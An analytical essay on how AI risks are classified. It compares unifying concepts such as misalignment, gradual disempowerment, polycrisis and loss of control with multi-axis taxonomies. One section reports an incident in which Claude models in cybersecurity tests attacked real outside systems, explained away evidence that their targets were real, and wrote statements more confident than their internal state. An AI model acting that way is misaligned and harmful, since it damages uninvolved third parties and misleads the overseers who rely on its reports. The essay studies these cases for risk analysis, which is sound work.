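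Christiano expected the cost of looking after human interests to be tiny. He imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income in a world where the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch described a faster process. Within a culture that wants to preserve human values, a subculture that cares only about efficiency makes the whole culture more productive, and a rival culture then copies it to keep up. No single step is alarming enough to make the leaders negotiate. Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would get ahead, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch's reply better explained why others would copy a subculture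 that was already ahead than how it would get ahead.

Governments might also intervene. Another participant argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to be killed along with everyone else. These powers are few enough to strike a bargain, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. On this view, aligning each system reasonably well with its user removes most of the risk. Critch was less hopeful, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century and cause human extinction, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single actor would take over the world.

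The hardest case for the misalignment view came from a commenter who imagined military AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. These systems make automatic threats, persuade their own leaders in good faith that the threats are safe, and then fight a war that moves too fast for anybody to stop. Defenders of the view replied that nobody would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so incompetent, and that an AI capable enough for the job should foresee the danger. Leaders might still misjudge a system's competence, for example by assuming that if it beats humans at many other tasks, it must also be good at deterrence. A system that sincerely tries to serve its user and fails is not misaligned in the ordinary sense, so if this catastrophe is possible, the concept of misalignment does not cover it.

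For the Production Web, Christiano's argument is strong. It's hard to see how the owners of the world's companies end up starving if the companies' AI systems are trying to help them. That makes misalignment a necessary part of the story, but competition may be just as necessary. In a later discussion of a similar story by Christiano, a commenter observed that fixing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed. If both are necessary, classifying the story as a misalignment problem is a choice about which cause to work on.

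### Gradual disempowerment

The economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well at present. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They think these systems' dependence on people to run them matters more, though it is less visible.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, by default the money stops going mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers need. A company that insists on close human oversight of its decisions may also lose out to competitors that don't.

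Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas spread when people find them useful or appealing, and an idea that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and consume cultural material could keep an idea going even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and this material became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

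States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people loses revenue, and its security forces may refuse to obey. Governments that live on oil income depend less on their citizens, so they can be less attentive to them. AI could supply revenue, administration and policing all at once.

Defenders of misalignment as a single concept can reply, as they did to Critch, that if every person and official had a capable, honest AI adviser, the advisers would warn them about the drift and help them resist it. Kulveit and colleagues consider a similar objection, that humans would notice the drift and coordinate to stop it. They answer that each system puts pressure on the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

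Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, those citizens can pay their bills, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their support.

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can still act on it. This point is strong for the late stages of the process but weaker for the early ones, when voters and governments still have most of their power. Honest AI advisers might also help people find agreements they would otherwise have missed, which the argument about pressure between systems doesn't rule out. Much depends on whether people believe the warning before it becomes too hard to act on it.

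Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also doubts that people would let gradual disempowerment happen without resisting. Gradual scenarios, Jedlička objects, include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies reflect on what is happening to them. People organize, fight back and change course, so the path is likely to branch or even reverse. If that is right, leaving gradual disempowerment out of a unifying concept matters less than it seems to. But the same argument leads to another scenario that a power-seeking concept can't easily cover. Jedlička thinks that people's expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a social upheaval before such AI exists, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

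Defenders could instead widen "misalignment", as Kulveit and colleagues have already done. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to AI. In this sense, gradual disempowerment is a misalignment problem, but addressing it requires different work. They say it is not enough to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions, because every system might follow its instructions exactly while civilization as a whole drifts away from what humans want. Among other things, they want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. An alignment researcher who studies deceptive models would learn little about either task from hearing the economy called "misaligned".

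### Polycrisis

Bales describes a catastrophe with no main cause. His polycrisis model consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is natural and useful to consider separately, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.
- INTERACTION: Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone.
- CATASTROPHE: The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

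For two harms A and B, INTERACTION is the claim that H(A, B), the harm they do together, is much greater than H(A) + H(B), the sum of the harm each does alone.

Suppose a cyberattack on a region's hospitals would kill 100 people, and a wave of false medical advice would also kill 100 if the hospitals were open. If both happen at once, people who follow the advice fall ill and have nowhere to go, and 1,000 die, including 800 whose deaths neither harm would have caused alone. Preventing either the cyberattack or the false advice would have saved 900 people. Anyone who ranks risks by the deaths their removal would prevent will therefore count 1,800 deaths in a disaster that killed 1,000. Bales notes the need to avoid this kind of double counting.

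A concept built on a single mechanism cannot classify the 800 deaths well. Listing them under "cyberattacks" leaves out the fact that better-informed people would have survived, and listing them under "disinformation" leaves out the closed hospitals.

Treating the whole episode as a single harm, perhaps called "AI disruption", would be a poor choice on practical grounds. HARMS leaves some room for it, because Bales admits that how people divide up harms is partly a practical matter. But the division should be useful, and nobody would find it useful to separate Monday's disinformation from Tuesday's. A single harm would conceal how the two harms interact, which somebody trying to prevent the disaster most needs to know. Keeping the hospitals' emergency systems offline, for example, might break the link between the harms even if neither could be prevented.

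A better defence of power-seeking as a unifying concept starts from what Bales assumes. He rules out a dominant actor and AI agents with insatiable goals, and he assumes without argument that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, at least with the help of AI tools. He has excluded the most dangerous kind of power-seeking AI, so it's no surprise that power-seeking AI plays little part in the world he describes. He also concentrates on how things could go wrong, setting aside, for example, the possibility that AI will help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. And CATASTROPHE doesn't require that the interactions be necessary for disaster, although he focuses on cases where they make disaster much worse or more likely.

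Bales compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, in which engineers examine failures plausible enough to matter without having to show that they will happen. His model is therefore good evidence against the claim that every serious AI risk has a common cause, provided that the world he assumes is possible. But he gives no probabilities, so the model doesn't help us judge whether power-seeking outweighs the other dangers.

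The definition of "catastrophe" can also exclude some risks before anyone has assessed how likely they are. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord had reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, as opposed to "any combination of events that is bad in sum", which rules out accumulative catastrophes by definition.

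Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic upheaval and violations of rights. These wear down society's ability to recover until society collapses. Bales regards her account and his own as complementary, with different framings and evidence. He emphasizes harms that multiply one another, while she emphasizes the slow loss of resilience.

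A defender of the decisive view could point out that every accumulative catastrophe also has a decisive moment, when the damage passes the threshold. But the event that pushes it past that threshold may be ordinary. If a bank fails after ten years of making bad loans, the last default explains little about what went wrong.

### What it costs to stretch a concept

All of these scenarios can end with people unable to steer events, so "loss of control" seems like it could cover them all. The term's recent history shows the effects of using it so broadly.

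Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use, in a report for Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They didn't find one in the AI literature. Writers disagree about whether loss of control requires an AI more intelligent than humans or only a "sufficiently capable" one, whether what is lost is control or oversight, and whether people could ever get control back. Official documents and legislation also differ on this last point.

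Other industries' definitions of "loss of control" did not help define it for AI. In cybersecurity, the term can mean unauthorized access to personal data. For car makers it can mean a vehicle leaving the driver's intended path, and in aviation an aircraft leaving its flight path. These meanings work well enough because engineers in each field know which machine they are talking about. AI researchers and officials have no such shared understanding. Stix and colleagues worry that officials will therefore raise the alarm over minor incidents or miss the early signs of a serious one.

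Their solution was to divide the concept by degree. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales: severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a rough proxy and sorted the results into three groups:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
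- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues don't intend the boundaries between degrees of loss of control to be exact. "Deviation" and "strict loss of control" have so little in common that the shared label "loss of control" is almost useless unless the degree is stated. Even this version of the concept doesn't cover gradual disempowerment. They left human disempowerment out of scope because it was too uncertain for their method, which relies on concrete scenarios.

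Their account gives some support to a broad concept. They argue that a malfunction, as well as misalignment, could cause a loss of control. In either case, they recommend looking at where an AI system is used, what it can affect and what it is permitted to do. An operator can limit an AI agent's access to a power grid without knowing whether the agent is more likely to scheme or to crash. The best reason to have a broad concept is that it groups cases that share a remedy, as it does here.

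Chin and colleagues went much further. They noticed that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require control *over* anything. Control over something isn't enough either, since a farmer who manages his fields well but can't cook will still go hungry.

They list four things that anyone in control needs. The first is the ability to set and change goals. The second is a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. The third is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety. The fourth is that the parts of the system pursue compatible goals. People can lose control when any of these fails, and they can lose it at one level while keeping it at another, or lose it to other people.

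All four of the disputed cases fit with a little effort. A society that watches only what is easy to measure has a sensing problem. The boards in Critch's story can't reconcile their companies' goals, and people whom AI has gradually displaced can no longer achieve what they want. In a polycrisis, the disturbances exceed society's capacity to respond. But the concept also covers much else. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control in their sense through AI that is far from superintelligent, and that the potential for such losses has long existed. A town that loses its harvest to a flood has lost control, and so has a company whose managers can't agree on a plan. A minister told that AI might cause a "loss of control" in this sense would not know whether to prepare for an escaped AI system, mass unemployment or poor results at a few companies.

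Widening a concept makes it cover more cases, but the label then rules out less. If a label fits 10 of 100 equally likely disaster scenarios, applying it to a case eliminates the other 90. A label that fits 80 eliminates only 20, and one that fits all 100 eliminates none. In information theory, a label that fits a share *p* of the scenarios provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so these three provide about 3.3, 0.3 and 0 bits.

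A wide label can still be worth having if the things it covers share properties that matter. "Mammal" covers thousands of species, yet somebody who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can infer that it is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk. Extending "power-seeking" to cover "You get what you measure" may be useful in the same way, because if the commenter was right about lock-in, preventing AI systems from entrenching themselves would keep that failure reversible. Extending "misalignment" to whole economies is harder to justify, since the methods that work on a model don't carry over to an economy.

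"Loss of control" is the hardest to judge. Its broadest version is useful mainly for its four requirements, because a person can check a scenario against each one and see which has failed. The version that treats loss of control as a matter of degree is useful mainly for its scales of severity and persistence. In both cases, people who set out to repair a single concept ended up asking several separate questions about each risk.

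## How does a multi-axis taxonomy classify a risk, and where does it break down?

Multi-axis taxonomies classify a risk by the answers to several questions, one per axis, and differ most in how they combine those answers. In one published design, each answer determines the next question. In another, users filter a database by the questions that interest them. A third gives every risk a value on every axis.

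### A decision tree about accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale harms from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Its method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. An engineer writes the failure at the root of the tree and splits it with a question whose answers cover all the possibilities, then splits the branches in the same way. In *TASRA*, the root is "AI technology causes harm on the scale of a society". Five yes-or-no questions follow, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

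| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading algorithms interact and crash the stock market |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, written to test a filter, leaks and spreads |
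| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and makes people distrust one another |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product despite signs that it harms users |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorists build an AI system to attack people |

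Five yeses lead to type 6, state weaponization.

Every case fits somewhere in this tree, because each question has only two answers and every path ends in a type. Types 2 to 6 all assume creators with shared expectations, who may not exist when many companies build many systems. Critch and Russell added type 1 to cover that possibility, and they criticize an earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy for lacking a similar type.

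A taxonomy can easily be exhaustive without being useful, though. Critch and Russell point out that one could sort every harm by whether it happens on a prime-numbered day of the month, but nobody would learn anything from this. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

Most of their types pass this test. For type 2, they suggest building AI systems that can predict how large an impact an action will have and avoid large impacts. That would do little about type 4, where the company already knows enough and needs outside auditors or regulators to make it act. Type 1 calls for an institution that can monitor how the systems of many companies affect one another.

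But type 1 is also where the tree loses the most information. Five independent yes-or-no questions would give 32 combinations, and the tree distinguishes only six. A famine caused by thousands of companies is type 1 whether they fail to notice it or all see it coming and carry on, because a "no" to the first question ends the classification before the question about expecting harm.

The questions are also about a technology's creators, not its users. Suppose a terrorist plans an attack with the help of an ordinary company's chatbot. The company meant no harm, so on a literal reading the attack isn't criminal weaponization. It would count as wilful indifference if the company foresaw a substantial risk, and as "worse than expected" if it foresaw only benefits. Someone looking for ways to stop terrorists probably wouldn't look in either category.

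### Two filters on a database

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the taxonomies in *The AI Risk Repository* from existing ones. The MIT-led team searched academic databases for classifications of AI risk, followed up the references and asked the authors what was missing. They copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

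The team sorted these using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers start coding with the existing classification that best suits their material. Whenever an item doesn't fit, they add a category or change the structure, and they continue until they can code everything.

Some documents classified broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", and others classified specific hazards, such as "noisy training data". Neither kind of category could be translated into the other, so the team made two taxonomies instead of one.

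The causal taxonomy has three axes. Entity records whether a decision or action by humans or by AI caused the risk, intent records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
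- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains divide into 24 subdomains. A user can combine the taxonomies, for example by comparing intentional and unintentional discrimination risks.

The two taxonomies aren't fully independent. Classifying a false news story under "malicious actors" rather than "misinformation" requires deciding that someone meant to deceive, which the intent axis is supposed to record separately.

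Each causal axis also has a residual category, "other", which holds 20 per cent of the risks on entity, 31 per cent on intent and 25 per cent on timing. Between 31 and 76 per cent of the risks in the database therefore lack a definite classification on at least one axis, depending on how much the "other" groups overlap. Much of this is because the team coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation. If a source did not say whether anyone intended the harm, the team coded the risk as "other" on intent.

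That rule is defensible, but it limits what we can learn from the numbers. The team coded 34 per cent of risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. These figures describe how people write about AI risk, not how often future harm will be deliberate. "Other" on the entity axis also mixes risks whose source was vague with risks that neither humans nor AI directly cause. A researcher looking for neglected dangers would want to discard the vague ones and study the rest closely.

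### Seven axes

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the researcher Ze Shen Chin places each risk on seven axes. His profile of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is very different from his profile of gradual loss of control, which is roughly gradual disempowerment.

| Axis | Possible values | Chemical or biological attack | Gradual loss of control |
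|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent, incompetent | Competent | Competent or variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI, a combination | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity: can one trace the harm to a single agent? | Single-agent, multi-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
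| Linearity: does the harm follow a direct path, or come from feedback and interacting failures? | Linear, non-linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach: does the harm stay with those directly involved? | Internalized, externalized | Internalized | Internalized |
| Order: is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order | First-order | First-order or variable |

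The double entries come from Chin, who writes "variable" when he discusses gradual loss of control and gives definite values in his summary.

Each value comes with suggested countermeasures. Those for "intentional" include checking customers' identities and securing models against theft. Those for "multi-agent" include mapping how AI agents interact, and those for "non-linear" include safety analysis that examines a whole system instead of looking for the part that broke.

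Three of the seven values in the attack's profile (single-agent, internalized and first-order) have no countermeasures of their own. "Competent" and "humans" both lead to the advice to test what models can do. Most of the other countermeasures come from the intent axis, so simply labelling the attack "misuse" would produce a similar list. The extra axes help more with gradual loss of control, because its most useful countermeasures come from polarity and linearity, which a division into accidents and misuse leaves out.

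### What an empty cell is worth

Six of Chin's axes have two values and one has three, which gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations, or cells. He describes six risks: the attack, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and conflict between countries racing to develop AI.

Six risks can fill more than six cells because Chin often enters "variable" for an axis. If "variable" means any value on that axis, his summary profiles cover 31 of the 192 cells. Environmental damage and international conflict account for 24 of those, since he leaves three axes open for each. A vaguely described risk fills more cells than a precisely described one, so the number of filled cells is a poor measure of coverage. Risks can also share a cell. For example, a cyberattack carried out by humans has the same seven values as a biological attack.

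That leaves 161 empty cells, but not every empty cell is a neglected danger. Chin picked his six risks because people commonly discuss them and their profiles differ, and he says the list is not exhaustive. Some cells are probably empty by definition. Chin defines second-order risks as unintended consequences of earlier effects, so it is hard to see what could go in the 48 cells that are both second-order and intentional. The number of empty cells also depends on how many axes the designer chose. Adding Critch and Russell's prime-numbered days as an eighth axis would double it to 322 without adding any dangers.

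An empty cell can still prompt someone to write a scenario for it. None of Chin's six risks is both intentional and incompetent, but such a case is easy to imagine. A criminal group might use an AI system to disable one company's computers, and the system might misjudge the attack and shut down hospitals in several countries. Tests of a model's cyberattack capability could miss this danger, since a clumsy model would get a reassuringly low score. Whether the scenario deserves attention depends on how plausible it is, which the grid doesn't measure.

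Small grids may be better at prompting new scenarios. A writer on the forum LessWrong had kept a list of AI threats for a year and felt that it had no structure. In June 2026 the writer crossed two axes, whether the threat comes from humans or from AI and whether agency is concentrated in one actor or spread over many. The grid had obvious places for two threats that weren't on the list. Races between leading AI companies were a human threat with agency split among a handful of actors, and failures among many AI systems were an AI threat with dispersed agency. Other people had already written about both, but the exercise quickly showed the writer what the list was missing. With so few cells, the writer could picture what belonged in each.

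### One real case in all three designs

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must find secret information on a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the machines online. When the models came across real systems, they attacked them. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines.

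Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic changed its mind and reported a fourth incident. The assessment found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it is willing to do harm to complete its task.

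The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the record to Claude Mythos 5, with the evidence edited to make this clearer, it kept attacking much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An unreleased research model stopped after it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

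Critch and Russell's tree doesn't strictly apply, because the harm was far from societal. If the same thing had happened on a much larger scale, its classification would depend on what "the technology" means, which Critch and Russell don't define. If it means the model, Anthropic is accountable for it, presumably expects it to affect society, and tests it because it might be dangerous. Anthropic meant no harm, so the case would be wilful indifference, which is an odd description of a safety test. If it means the test, its creators expected no effect on the outside world, so the case would be "bigger than expected", the type Critch and Russell illustrate with a laboratory leak. If it means the model and the test environment together, two companies made it, and the case could be classified as diffusion of responsibility.

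Timing is the easiest axis of the MIT causal taxonomy to apply, since Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), a public record of one of the incidents, lists Irregular and Anthropic as having "deployed" the system.

The entity axis has no clear answer, because people misconfigured the test and AI systems chose to attack. Intent is harder still, because the answer depends on whose intent counts. Anthropic did not mean to attack anyone. The models meant to break into the systems they found, but perhaps not to harm anybody real. The record is fairly clear for Opus 4.7, whose written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to infer what the model believed from what it wrote. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity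 found weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Coding Mythos 5 on the intent axis would therefore require settling what the model believed, which Anthropic has not done even with full access to the model.

Under the domain taxonomy, Anthropic's July account suggests a lack of robustness, while its September account suggests the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That title doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. The subdomain's description fits better because it includes acting against the goals of designers.

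Chin's entity axis fits the incident better than MIT's because "a combination of humans and AI" describes what happened. His competency axis fits less well, since the models were competent at breaking in but not at working out where they were. Classifying the incident as linear is debatable, because several small lapses had to coincide: an open connection, instructions that set no limits on where to search, and logs that nobody was watching. Chin explains non-linear harm with a theory about this kind of interaction between minor failures.

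The people and programs that classify incidents also disagreed about the case. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry coded automatically by software, attributes the harm to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. It lists the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", roughly the opposite of what they were doing. It also treats the three incidents disclosed in July as one event, while the AI Incident Database gives each a separate number. Anthropic counts seven test runs across all four incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list as unsolved when one incident ends and whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many.

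A single label would not have avoided these problems. Within six weeks, Anthropic reversed its own verdict on whether this was an alignment failure. Using several axes at least shows that only the account of the models' reasoning changed, while the misconfiguration, the timing and the victims stayed the same. This helps in choosing remedies, because cutting test machines off from the internet is sensible on either account, while changing how the models are trained makes sense mainly on the second.

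The problem with intent also has a fairly simple fix, which is to code it separately for each actor. Anthropic's entry would be "unintentional", and the entry for Mythos 5 might be "reckless", though none of the designs offers that value for an AI system.

### Negligence, between accident and misuse

Humans can also be reckless without intending harm. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher David Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change, and that dividing risks into accidents and misuse hides this. He expects competition and misaligned incentives to lead companies to deploy AI negligently. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger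 thinks plenty of people are selfish enough to accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objects less to the two terms than to treating them as the only options.

Many replies were about English usage. Commenters pointed out that engineers call foreseeable disasters accidents and still blame people for them. The official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. One commenter thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse everyone, because it suggests that no person or organization did wrong. Another doubted that "recklessness" would help, because researchers who don't feel reckless would decide the warning wasn't meant for them.

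The commenters also had a more substantial argument. An AI system might kill everyone because the people who switched it on wanted that, or it might do so against their wishes. Newcomers to the subject tend to assume that the danger comes from people who want this outcome, and one commenter found that they kept assuming it after many corrections. People who believe this will concentrate on keeping AI away from villains. On the commenters' view, a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI belongs with the accidents, since his wishes make no difference once he can't carry them out.

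Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. He also objected that talking about "the people who switched it on" assumes a single system with identifiable operators, which rules out some possible dangers.

Both sides have a point. Whether anyone wanted the harm matters for deciding whom or what to guard against, and whether anyone expected it matters for blame and regulation. An axis with the values "intentional" and "unintentional" can record only one of these distinctions. Critch and Russell's tree has a separate question for each, so Krueger's negligent companies fit under type 4.

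Without that separation, the same case can get opposite codes. AI companies know that their data centres cause carbon emissions, but emissions aren't their goal. Chin codes environmental damage as unintentional. Slattery and colleagues use a definition of intentional risk, "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", that would include the emissions if read literally.

Incentives, the other half of Krueger's complaint, are harder to fit into a taxonomy. Chin's linearity axis covers some of them. In the MIT scheme, "competitive dynamics" is one of 24 subdomains, so a coder who may pick only one has to choose between the misaligned system and the race that led a company to release it too early.

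### A bioweapon with "internalized" reach

Some of Chin's codes look wrong. He defines a risk's reach as internalized if the consequences mostly stay with people or organizations directly involved in the chain of activity, and he codes chemical and biological attacks this way. But most people who died in an engineered pandemic would have had no part in making or releasing the pathogen. He also codes sudden loss of control as internalized, though his example of it ends in human extinction.

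One could defend him by saying that the target of an attack is directly involved in it. Chin takes the idea from economics, where an externality is a cost that falls on somebody outside a transaction, and a poisoner's victim is hardly a bystander. That might work for a single poisoning. It doesn't work for a disease that spreads far beyond its target, or for the Claude tests, whose victims had no connection to the exercise. (Chin codes cyberattacks as internalized as well.)

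The error matters in practice because "externalized" is the value that prompts impact assessments and analysis of effects on third parties. A checklist based on the attack's profile would omit both. But the mistake is easy to find and fix, because Chin had to choose a value on each axis, so a reader can dispute one and keep the other six. If he had written only "catastrophic misuse", nobody could have noticed that he was overlooking the bystanders.

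### Do independent coders agree?

A single odd classification may be one author's mistake, but if careful people working separately keep classifying the same risk differently, the problem is more likely in the categories.

The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

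Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing gives about 0. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or might have. In a random sample of 150 used to check agreement between coders, alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it. The second figure means that coders disagreed about the failure roughly a third as often as chance would predict, and the paper therefore treats all its findings about failures as provisional. Agreement was lowest at contested boundaries, including the one between improper and malicious use, which again depends on intent.

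Some of the difficulty comes from allowing only one answer. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the main failure as poor reliability, although they consider that the less important cause. They describe the detector's error as ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the school's procedure, which had no step for a person to check the alarm before the police came.

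Agreement between coders can be much higher. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two coders sorted 1,060 negative impacts from news reports into 16 categories of risk and reached an alpha of 0.97. They worked from a summary of each impact and had to identify only the kind of risk, not who was at fault or what anyone intended. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders tagged five AI security incidents, and their tags overlapped by 71 per cent on average. That figure is not corrected for chance, and five incidents is a very small sample.

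Agreement is lowest on judgements of degree. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents. MIT measured their agreement with weighted kappa, a related statistic with a similar scale that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.31 on how severe the harm was and 0.56 on its risk level under the EU's AI Act. With only ten incidents, reclassifying one can noticeably change these scores, so they can only suggest a problem.

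These studies used different incidents, categories and coders, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Still, it is plausible that coders agree more easily on what happened than on why it happened or how bad it was. This is a problem for designs such as Chin's, which derive many of their countermeasures from causes.

Adding axes makes coders less likely to produce identical profiles. Suppose two coders agree 90 per cent of the time on each axis, and their disagreements are independent across axes. They will give the same complete profile 73 per cent of the time with three axes (0.9³) but only 48 per cent of the time with seven (0.9⁷). This matters little to someone who filters a database by one axis at a time, but it would add a good deal of noise to a count of the cases in each of 192 cells.

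Designers can use disagreement between coders to improve their categories. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) had volunteers classify real incidents and revised the definitions each week based on the cases where the volunteers disagreed. This can remove disagreements caused by unclear wording, but it won't help when coders understand the categories and disagree about what happened, as they might over Mythos 5.

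The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues see little harm in this. Conflicting legal definitions cause real trouble because they determine what companies must report, but taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms describe different aspects of an incident and can coexist. Sidhu and colleagues do note that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole database.

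Language models could do that work. In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five taxonomies, after the researchers clarified its instructions on the EU risk levels. They tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the model may do worse on new incidents. MIT also suggests having the model score how relevant every category is instead of choosing one. The school's weapons detector could then count as both an unreliable system and a failure of human oversight.

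## Does a single message communicate AI risk better, and does it crowd out other concerns?

If a unifying threat concept is useful anywhere, it should be in talking to the public, because a petition or headline has room for only one or two ideas, not the seven axes or 24 subdomains that analysts can work with. Researchers have barely tested whether one message about AI risk works better than a list. They have better evidence on whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does.

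### A sentence that many people could sign

On 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a US congressman, a climate scientist and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations.

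The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names an outcome but no mechanism, which is probably why people with different threat models could sign it. Stuart Russell, who helped design the decision tree that starts with diffusion of responsibility, signed it. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that many smaller harms could build up to a catastrophe. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind signed six months after safety researchers there had settled on misaligned power-seeking as their consensus threat model. A statement about power-seeking machines, or one about accumulating social harms, would probably have lost some of these signatories.

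The statement came with a preamble more than twice its length, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the organizers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who worried privately would know how many others did too. A list of names does this well, and the signatories don't need to agree on causes.

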